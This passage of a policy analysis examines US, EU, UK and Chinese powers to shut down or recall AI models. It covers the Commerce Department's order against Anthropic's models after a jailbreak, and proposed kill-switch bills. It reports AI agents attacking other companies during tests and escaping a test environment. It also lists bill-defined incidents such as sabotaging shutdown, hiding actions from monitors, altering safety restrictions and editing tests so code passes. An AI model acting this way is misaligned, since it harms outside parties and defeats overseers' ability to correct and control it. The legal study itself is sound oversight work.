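Anthropic tested other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a large financial stake in these results. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end.

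An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's tests, because the official was talking about what the underlying model could do, while Anthropic was talking about what the jailbreak had got out of it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes these as two theories of control. Under one, a government restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, while under the other, a sensitive capability is enough. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second theory too easily, since nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

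Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak produced seems more convincing than the government's. Officials also had reason to worry about the harmful abilities the safeguards were meant to block, but one narrow bypass is weak evidence that anyone could reach the rest of them. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, Commerce's model-testing centre, called both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order.

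Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally. But by the night of the shutdown the company had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it apparently knew what the jailbreak was. It still lacked a written statement of the facts the government relied on, which it would have needed to contest them.

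According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government then acted "reluctantly". An official told Axios that the talks had started early on Friday and lasted for hours. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no further details of the threat. In all these accounts, Anthropic was asked to withdraw Fable 5 and didn't. The accounts differ on how much time it had and whether the government gave it the option of fixing the jailbreak instead. Ninety minutes was not enough to build a fix, but Anthropic could have paused access while it worked on one. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that a pause would have prevented the order.

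Officials have also given more than one reason for acting. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, while officials talked to Anthropic about the jailbreak. Semafor, citing a single source, reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

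Some people suspected that the earlier disputes with Anthropic had motivated the order. Two days after the order, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, celebrated that his department had already thrown Anthropic out (Fortune, 2026). Sacks insisted that the disputes played no part. People outside the government can't determine the motive from what has been published, but a written finding would have given them something to check it against.

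### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the two sides were deadlocked. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can currently build such safeguards, so requiring them before lifting the order would have amounted to a permanent ban.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let him change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original order. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because Commerce could choose who used it.

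Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, and those requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Mythos 5 returned to roughly 100 vetted American institutions, according to Maldonado, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones.

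Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in his final letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The exact terms are not public.

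Anthropic did publish a longer list of its own promises. It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government tests.

### The order compared with a recall power

The order stopped use of the models more effectively than almost any product recall. Anthropic took them offline in an evening, whereas Samsung spent months getting its phones back from customers. The shutdown also affected every user, although the letter concerned only foreigners.

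Little else about the order resembled a recall power. Amazon had no duty to tell the government about the jailbreak, and Jassy raised it on a call about another subject. In negotiations after the order, Anthropic promised to report significant jailbreaks itself, but this duty binds only one company and is backed by the threat of new controls. The government's access for investigation also came from Anthropic's cooperation, which allowed CAISI to test the new safeguards.

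The regulation sets a rough legal test, an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use, but nobody outside the government knows how Commerce decided that these two models met it. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis, the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the order, and asked who would decide. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's public notice process for identifying emerging technologies.

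Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that BIS had not consulted other departments through the process it uses for licences, and did not have to. A company applying for an export licence may therefore get a review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that Anthropic did not get before the order took its two newest models offline.

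Anthropic had no right to a hearing before or after the order. The FDA can also stop a medical device before a hearing, but it must then hear the maker within ten days. Anthropic met officials sooner than that, and the dispute took 18 days, compared with more than five years for the CPSC's case against Amazon. But the meetings were at the government's discretion, and no independent official would have had a role in them. Spencer Fane finds no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce reimposes the controls.

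The order did not require Anthropic to do anything for its users, such as refund them. In practice, Anthropic's older models served as a replacement, and the new classifier was a repair. CAISI's tests gave some check on it, but only Anthropic has made the result public, and Commerce has not explained what the classifier had to achieve.

### Costs to users and allies

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Most of them probably went back to an older model during the shutdown. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had a harder time. Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day shutdown is too long for the small credits that usually compensate for an outage, but perhaps too short to justify ending a contract.

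Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few hospitals or companies can have depended on it heavily. The same order against a model in use for a year would have been much more disruptive, and officials might have hesitated longer before issuing it.

Many of Anthropic's own foreign-born engineers lost access to the models while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the order could make investors doubt the ability of the company, recently valued at $965 billion, to keep up with its rivals. Kahn also quoted people who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand". The criticism seems a little unfair, because a developer that honestly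 describes a dangerous capability is doing what a regulator would want.

Allied governments had more reason to complain. Some had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and they lost it because of a jailbreak in a different version of the model. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security notes the irony that, a week earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to make sure no supplier could cut off the United States in this way.

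Maldonado expects Chinese developers of open-weight models to benefit, because American officials cannot recall those models. Allies may well want a second supplier after the order, but a few weeks of disruption probably won't make many of them give up the most capable models.

### What the order changed for other developers

President Trump's 2 June executive order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. But after the letter to Anthropic, an administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

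OpenAI then limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this formalised government approval of new models without a law that requires it. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate in itself, but objects that one president can decide such cases in secret. It notes that in August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it.

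At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that developers have now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread. BIS may already have used them again without the public knowing, because it sends "is informed" letters privately. The June order became public only because Anthropic announced it and someone gave reporters a copy of the letter.

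## The European Union's power to withdraw or recall a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand the model's weights to check a warning and, in an emergency, order a model off the market before finishing its investigation. It has held most of these powers since 2 August 2026 and the emergency power since 10 August, but by early December it had announced only requests for information.

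The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". In the European Commission's online text, *Article 3* defines these risks as ones that are specific to the most capable models, can spread widely through the products built on them, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

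### From a warning to an evaluation

The developer of such a model must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This duty is in Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A serious incident must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
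- serious harm to property or the environment
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

Nobody has yet used the weapons-capable model to hurt anyone, so its developer would not have to report it as an incident. American state laws would not require an incident report either.

But Article 55 also requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, including those from the model's use. A developer that confirmed the weapons capability, found that no filter reliably blocked it, and left the model online would probably break this rule even if no attack followed.

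Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, and Meta as the main holdout. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, and must update it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A signatory would almost certainly have to update its report after the evaluator's discovery.

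The evaluator could also go directly to the AI Office. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

The evaluator could instead approach the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. Suspicion is a low threshold, and nobody has to have been harmed. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons, and a simple majority of the panel must support it, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Commission may use its powers in response,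 but it doesn't have to.

The Commission would probably begin by asking the developer for its test results. *Article 91* lets it request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. The developer must supply the information, and the Commission can fine it for refusing or for giving misleading information.

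If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 allows an evaluation to assess compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

The Commission set the rules for access to models in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force from 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Officials can ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and may also have to turn off any logging of what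 the officials do.

These rules would matter a great deal for the weapons-capable model, because employee-level access should let officials test it with its filters off. With only the public version, they would mostly learn how well the filters worked. CAISI, the American testing centre, gets such access only if a developer agrees.

### What happens if a developer refuses a request

Article 93 lists the measures the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask for mitigation, such as stronger safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it.

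The clause on withdrawal and recall sets no further condition. Read literally, it requires the Commission to have an evaluation before asking for a better filter, but not before asking for a recall. Judges would probably reject this reading in an ordinary case, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and withdrawing a model that nobody has examined is hard to justify. But it could help the Commission against a developer that refused to let anyone evaluate its model.

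Although the Commission "requests" these measures, *Article 101* lets it fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, part of the Act's introductory text, confirms that legislators intended this. By contrast, a company can refuse an FDA request for a drug recall without a penalty for the refusal itself. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1 percent of turnover for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3 percent limit for those refusals too.

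For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion. But refusing might sometimes be cheaper than complying. A developer that earned a tenth of its worldwide revenue from one model's European users would lose more by withdrawing it for four months than by paying the maximum fine, although it would risk another fine if it kept refusing. Article 101 only grants the power to impose fines. It mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally grow with each day of delay, but only in a passage on how to set the amount.

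Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. It also closely resembles a negotiated recall at the CPSC, and many cases would probably end this way.

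The Commission can reopen proceedings to fine a developer if the developer has broken its commitments or supplied misleading information, if requested measures don't work, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. These rules give the Commission a basis for checking a developer's corrective work, but they don't require regular progress reports like those for an FDA recall.

### What it would mean to recall a model

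The Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, but not for models, even in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 3* that includes the July 2026 amendments. A recall is any measure aimed at returning a system to the developer, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A withdrawal prevents the supply of a system that is still in the supply chain. The Act's definition of "making available on the market" does cover models, so the power to restrict a model's availability is clearer.

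The obvious approach is to apply the definitions for systems to models. Withdrawing a hosted model would then mean refusing new customers, and recalling it would mean cutting off existing ones, though the developer would probably do both at once. For an open-weight model, the Commission could ask the developer to take the files down and perhaps to warn people who had downloaded them, but it could not get the copies back. Other companies may have built products on the model, and the Act doesn't specify what a recall would require of them.

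A recall would presumably apply only within the EU, since the Act regulates supply to the EU market. A developer could block European users and keep serving everyone else. That might be enough for a model that broke a European copyright rule, but a terrorist could still use the weapons-capable model from another continent, or from Europe through a connection that hid their location. To prevent that, the Commission would need other governments to act as well, or the developer to choose to withdraw the model everywhere.

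It is also doubtful that Article 93 covers a model that has never been released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission can't stop it from testing an experimental model, even if the tests are dangerous.

The Commission has a more explicit power over products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example. If such a system breaks the Act, the office must order its developer to take the necessary measures and can withdraw or recall the system. It can also impose penalties of up to 5 percent of the developer's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

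This power is stronger than the one in Article 93 but fits the weapons-capable model less well. The AI Office would need to show that the chatbot had broken one of the Act's rules, and few of the rules for systems apply to a general chatbot. The strictest rules, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring, don't take effect until December 2027.

### Hearings and interim measures

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Outside lawyers and experts whom it names can normally see everything in the file except the authorities' internal papers and other confidential information, but they may not share what they see with the developer. The Commission generally has five years to impose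 a fine, although investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Before the Commission requests a measure, the company has rights under Article 94, which borrows them from general EU product law. The company normally gets at least ten working days to be heard. If a health or safety risk makes the matter too urgent for that, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The FDA's procedure for dangerous medical devices is similar, except that the FDA always acts first.

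Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures before opening fine proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". For a hosted model, this would presumably mean switching off access in the EU, because the Act counts supplying a model for use as making it available.

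An interim order requires a *prima facie* finding that the developer has broken the Act, so danger alone is not enough. *Prima facie* means that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. For the weapons-capable model, the Commission could point to the duty to mitigate systemic risks, but its case would be harder to make if the developer had only just learned of the capability and was still working around the clock to address it.

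A developer might also challenge the interim power. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures. The Commission added them in an implementing regulation, which is only supposed to settle the details of powers that legislators have already granted. But the Commission has a good precedent in Camera Care, a 1980 competition case in which the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could order interim measures even though the regulation it was enforcing didn't mention them. The court thought the Commission needed this power to enforce the rules effectively, and the same argument would apply to a dangerous model.

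### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them 29 August and describes two sets. In the first, the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

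The August requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91 contains no such exception for models, so a developer that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked other companies during tests, a journalist asked the Commission on 11 September what it could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

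On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about these incidents, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that both companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen thought that developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, a stricter reporting duty would only partly solve the problem.

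Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act contains no such rule, and a rule based on developers' own descriptions would encourage them to describe their models as safe.

As of early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a request for measures under Article 93. On 2 December it questioned Apple, Google and Meta about apps that make fake nude images, but it used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

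Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and it makes sense to gather facts first. Virkkunen told ECO that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that formal investigations are possible. The AI Office may also be understaffed. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An urgent case about biological weapons would need experts in both AI and biology within days, and the office hasn't yet had to show that it can find them.

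### The United Kingdom and China

If someone warned the British government about the weapons-capable model, officials could test it only with the developer's agreement, because no statute gives the government's AI Security Institute power over developers. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 let authorities suspend, withdraw or recall dangerous consumer products, but they implemented an EU directive written with physical goods in mind, and it is doubtful that they cover a hosted model. The most plausible basis for a shutdown is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It allows emergency regulations, including bans on specified activities, if an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or security has occurred or is about to occur. The need for the regulations must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of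 receiving them, and they expire after at most 30 days, although the government can make new ones. A court might not accept that a capability nobody had misused meant an emergency was "about to occur".

Chinese authorities could probably suspend the model more easily. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. Providers must not generate content that endangers national security, which would presumably include help with a biological weapon. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can order it to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. But the measures don't apply to models that a company develops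 but doesn't offer to the public in China.

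## The case for a power to order a shutdown

On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a federal official order an AI developer to shut down a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security do this after certain incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce do it before anything had gone wrong, if a model presented an imminent risk of catastrophe. In November, three House members outlined another bill with an emergency power, and California's governor published recommendations for a state one. None of these proposals is law yet. Only the FRONTIER Act would clearly let an official act on the weapons-capable model.

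### Why supporters want a law

The federal government mostly checks frontier models with their developers' consent. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that President Trump's June order let developers choose whether to submit new models for review, and the September accord has no legal force. A company can leave either arrangement whenever it likes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-wrote the November outline, wants a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

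This worry is reasonable even if developers make their promises in good faith. A developer that promises to withdraw any dangerous model gives up nothing until it has one. By then the model may bring in much of the developer's revenue, and the engineers who found the danger may be arguing with colleagues who think it is exaggerated.

Supporters also argue that reports achieve little if the officials who receive them can't act on them, as in California. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework with a similar gap. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the framework's government evaluator could test a model but not block its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would eventually let private auditors take over the testing, but says the government "must always retain the authority to act when the private layer fails".

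This argument is supported by what happened in June, when Anthropic resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 and complied only with an order. Anthropic may well have been right about the jailbreak, but a developer that was wrong about a worse problem could also have refused.

A third argument is that a statute would replace improvised orders with known rules. When Congressman Ted Lieu and his Republican co-author, Nathaniel Moran, announced the Kill Switch Act, they complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Developers might benefit as much as officials, because a good statute would give them the written evidence and the right to a hearing that Anthropic lacked in June.

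This is probably the best argument for a new law, because even people who trust developers can accept it. The government has already stopped two models on doubtful legal authority and would presumably try again in an emergency, so developers won't be safe from shutdown orders if Congress does nothing. But the argument works only if the new law replaces these improvised orders. If Commerce could still send a private export letter whenever it found the statute inconvenient, developers would face two shutdown powers instead of one. The Kill Switch Act has this problem because it leaves export controls as they are, while the FRONTIER Act tries to solve it.

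Some supporters also make a commercial case. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. If he is right, developers already have a good reason to build in a shutdown capability, and his argument doesn't explain why an official should be able to order its use. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That requirement is much easier to support than a power for officials to decide when a developer must shut a model down.

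### The two House bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would both let an agency head act before a hearing, as the FDA does with dangerous medical devices. The table compares the two bills.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
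| Which models | Systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | An imminent catastrophic risk from developing, releasing or internally using a model |
| What an order can require | Any proportionate step, from suspending one account to shutting the system down | Suspending or restricting all or part of the model's development, release or internal use |
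| How long it lasts | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary can renew |
| Penalty for defying it | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day for each violation; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| Appeal | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days; federal appeals court within 60 days | Hearing on request within 10 days, with a decision due 30 days later; federal district court once the order is final |

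The Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of incident:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

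The last of these could cover many incidents, including minor ones. For example, a programming agent that edits a test so that its faulty code passes has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. Developers would have to report every covered incident within 15 days, so Homeland Security might receive many trivial reports. It couldn't order much in response to those, because an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

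But the Secretary can't order anything until one of these incidents "has occurred", and the weapons-capable model hasn't caused any of them. It does what its users ask, it hasn't hidden anything, and nobody has died. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions a "credible risk" only in its instructions for writing rules, which describe when graduated measures, such as slowing a system or disabling one capability, might apply. The power to give emergency orders doesn't depend on those instructions and requires an incident.

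The bill might not have covered Fable 5 either, although the sponsors cite the June shutdown as one of the two problems it addresses. A user getting around a safeguard isn't obviously the same as a system pursuing its own goal. Also, the Amazon researchers who found the jailbreak were probably doing structured testing, which the bill excludes. Commerce might therefore have used export law again.

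The bill is stronger on what happens after an order. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The maximum fine for defying an order is nearly fifteen times what the smallest covered company earns from its systems in a day, though it would matter much less to the largest. If Homeland Security doesn't answer a company's petition within five days, the petition fails automatically, so the department could reject it without giving reasons.

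### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

The July attack on Hugging Face prompted the bill, but Anadolu noted soon afterwards that the attack might not have triggered the emergency power because it happened during an evaluation.

The bill's text supports this objection. Every covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test. Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents had got out. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could concede that its environment was uncontrolled and argue that the test was still structured. A court might well reject this argument, since it would protect careless testing as much as careful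 testing, but officials in the middle of an emergency would have to take the risk that it wouldn't.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers the models involved. A covered company must make its technology available to others and must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. One of the two models in the attack was still in internal testing, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had come out only that summer. If "such technology" means a particular model, the bill would not have applied, because OpenAI had earned nothing from either model in 2025. On that reading, the bill would never cover a model in the year of its release, which can't be what the sponsors want. If it means all of a company's large systems together, OpenAI would easily qualify. The internal model would probably count too, because the definition of a covered system doesn't require it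 to be available to outsiders.

Homeland Security could fix this second problem, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule within 90 days. It couldn't use that power to change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exemption.

The sponsors don't appear to have answered the objection directly. In their announcement, they claim that the bill addresses the attack on Hugging Face, but they describe the future incidents it would cover as cases where a "deployed" model goes rogue or has weak guardrails. Lieu argued in an August interview that Congress should pass the bill quickly because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He was right about the hacking, but the known attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents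 began in tests.

Some exemption for testing makes sense. Evaluators deliberately provoke models into sabotage and deception, and if each success risked a shutdown, developers would have a reason to test less thoroughly. Congress could keep the exemption but end it as soon as a system affects people or computers outside the test. The bill would then cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. An order would still have come too late to prevent that attack, since OpenAI took four days to work out that the agents were its own. But the order could have required OpenAI to stop similar tests.

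### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's help with a weapon counts only if that help isn't publicly available.

So an "imminent" catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This seems to require that the risk exist now, not that an attack be close. If so, the weapons-capable model would qualify as soon as Commerce had good reason to believe the evaluator. Its developer would argue that Congress must have meant more than that by "imminent", and a court might agree.

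The attack on Hugging Face fits this test less well. The bill covers development and internal use, so it wouldn't matter that the agents were in an evaluation. But the Secretary would have to find that they could go on to cause catastrophic harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the bill's strongest provisions, including the emergency power, apply only at that threshold. A developer whose agents repeatedly broke into other companies and did modest damage might never meet the threshold.

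The Secretary must start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, Commerce must tell the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent, in which case the Secretary must explain why in writing. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. To keep the restrictions in place, Commerce must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the factual basis, and must make a new finding each time it renews the order. A provisional order could still last much longer than the June dispute did.

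The Secretary can limit an order to particular people, uses or means of access, though the bill doesn't set out a series of steps as the Kill Switch Act does. The Secretary can also make an order apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, Commerce could forbid a developer to let its model answer biology questions from unvetted users until it had a better filter. Each order must state what would end it and, if the developer could make the model safe enough, how to do so. Anthropic would have found such a statement useful in June, when officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer can't avoid it by releasing a slightly altered copy.

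Commerce would also be more likely to hear about a dangerous capability. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, as well as incidents. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to their records. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

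Such an order would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue to stop any other attempt. This limit is a sensible response to the June order, but officials could try to get around it by giving a different reason. A future secretary could cite the danger from foreign military-intelligence users, as Lutnick did in June, and claim that the limit didn't apply. The bill covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a judge could consider more than the official reason, but the developer would need evidence of the real one.

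### What has happened to the bills since July

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

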